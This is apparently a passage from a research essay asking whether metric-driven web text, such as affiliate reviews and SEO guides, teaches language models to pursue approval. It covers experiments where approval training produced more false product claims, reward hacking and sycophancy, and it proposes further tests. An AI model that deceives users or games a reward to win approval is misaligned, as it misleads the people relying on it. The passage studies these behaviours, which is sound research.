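A 10 percent share of misleading reviews rises to 11.8 percent after one round. If the developers repeat the process with the new model each time, the share reaches 43 percent after ten rounds. A model that imitates a fixed collection in which 10 percent of reviews mislead should stay near 10 percent however long it trains. What people wrote therefore limits how much a model pursues a score through imitation, but if training newly rewards that pursuit, it can keep growing as long as the audience prefers the results.

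El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, so the extra false claims came from training on approval, not from a request to deceive. But they did not test whether the models had learned to aim for approval. The models may have learned only phrases that won it, such as a claim about "high-quality materials". Switching to an audience that preferred accurate pitches, and telling the models so, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

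### The distance to ordinary web text

The most obvious difference between these experiments and ordinary pretraining is that ordinary pretraining mixes any one kind of text with far more of other kinds. This difference is large for Hu and colleagues, who trained each model on 92 or 150 million tokens about a single habit. It is smaller for *Alignment Pretraining*, where the added documents made up about 1 percent of the text. By the rough estimate made earlier, affiliate pages alone may make up 0.5 to 2.4 percent of filtered web text, so text written to some metric could easily be as common as the documents that changed the models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

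A bigger difference is that the experimental documents explained the behaviour. Those in *Alignment Pretraining* described a situation, what an AI system chose to do and why it rejected the alternative. Affiliate reviews rarely mention the commission, and a model can predict most of them without taking it into account. Hu and colleagues deliberately left examples of reward hacking out of their documents, whereas most text written to a metric consists of examples with no explanation.

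The documents were also about AI systems, and the tests measured how an AI assistant would act. To learn the same behavior from reviewers, students and people posting on Twitter, a model would have to extend their habits to a different kind of writer. The results on sycophancy suggest that this happens to some extent, since base models' answers showed a general tendency to defer. But deference is common in many kinds of writing and much simpler than working out what a ranking rewards and writing to suit it.

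Guides to SEO and audience growth are the web pages most like the documents in these experiments. They state the aim outright, explain which methods work and often recommend them. Researchers could vary the amount of this material in pretraining, as *Alignment Pretraining* did with text about AI, then tell each model that a site has changed what it pays for and ask it to write a product review for that site.
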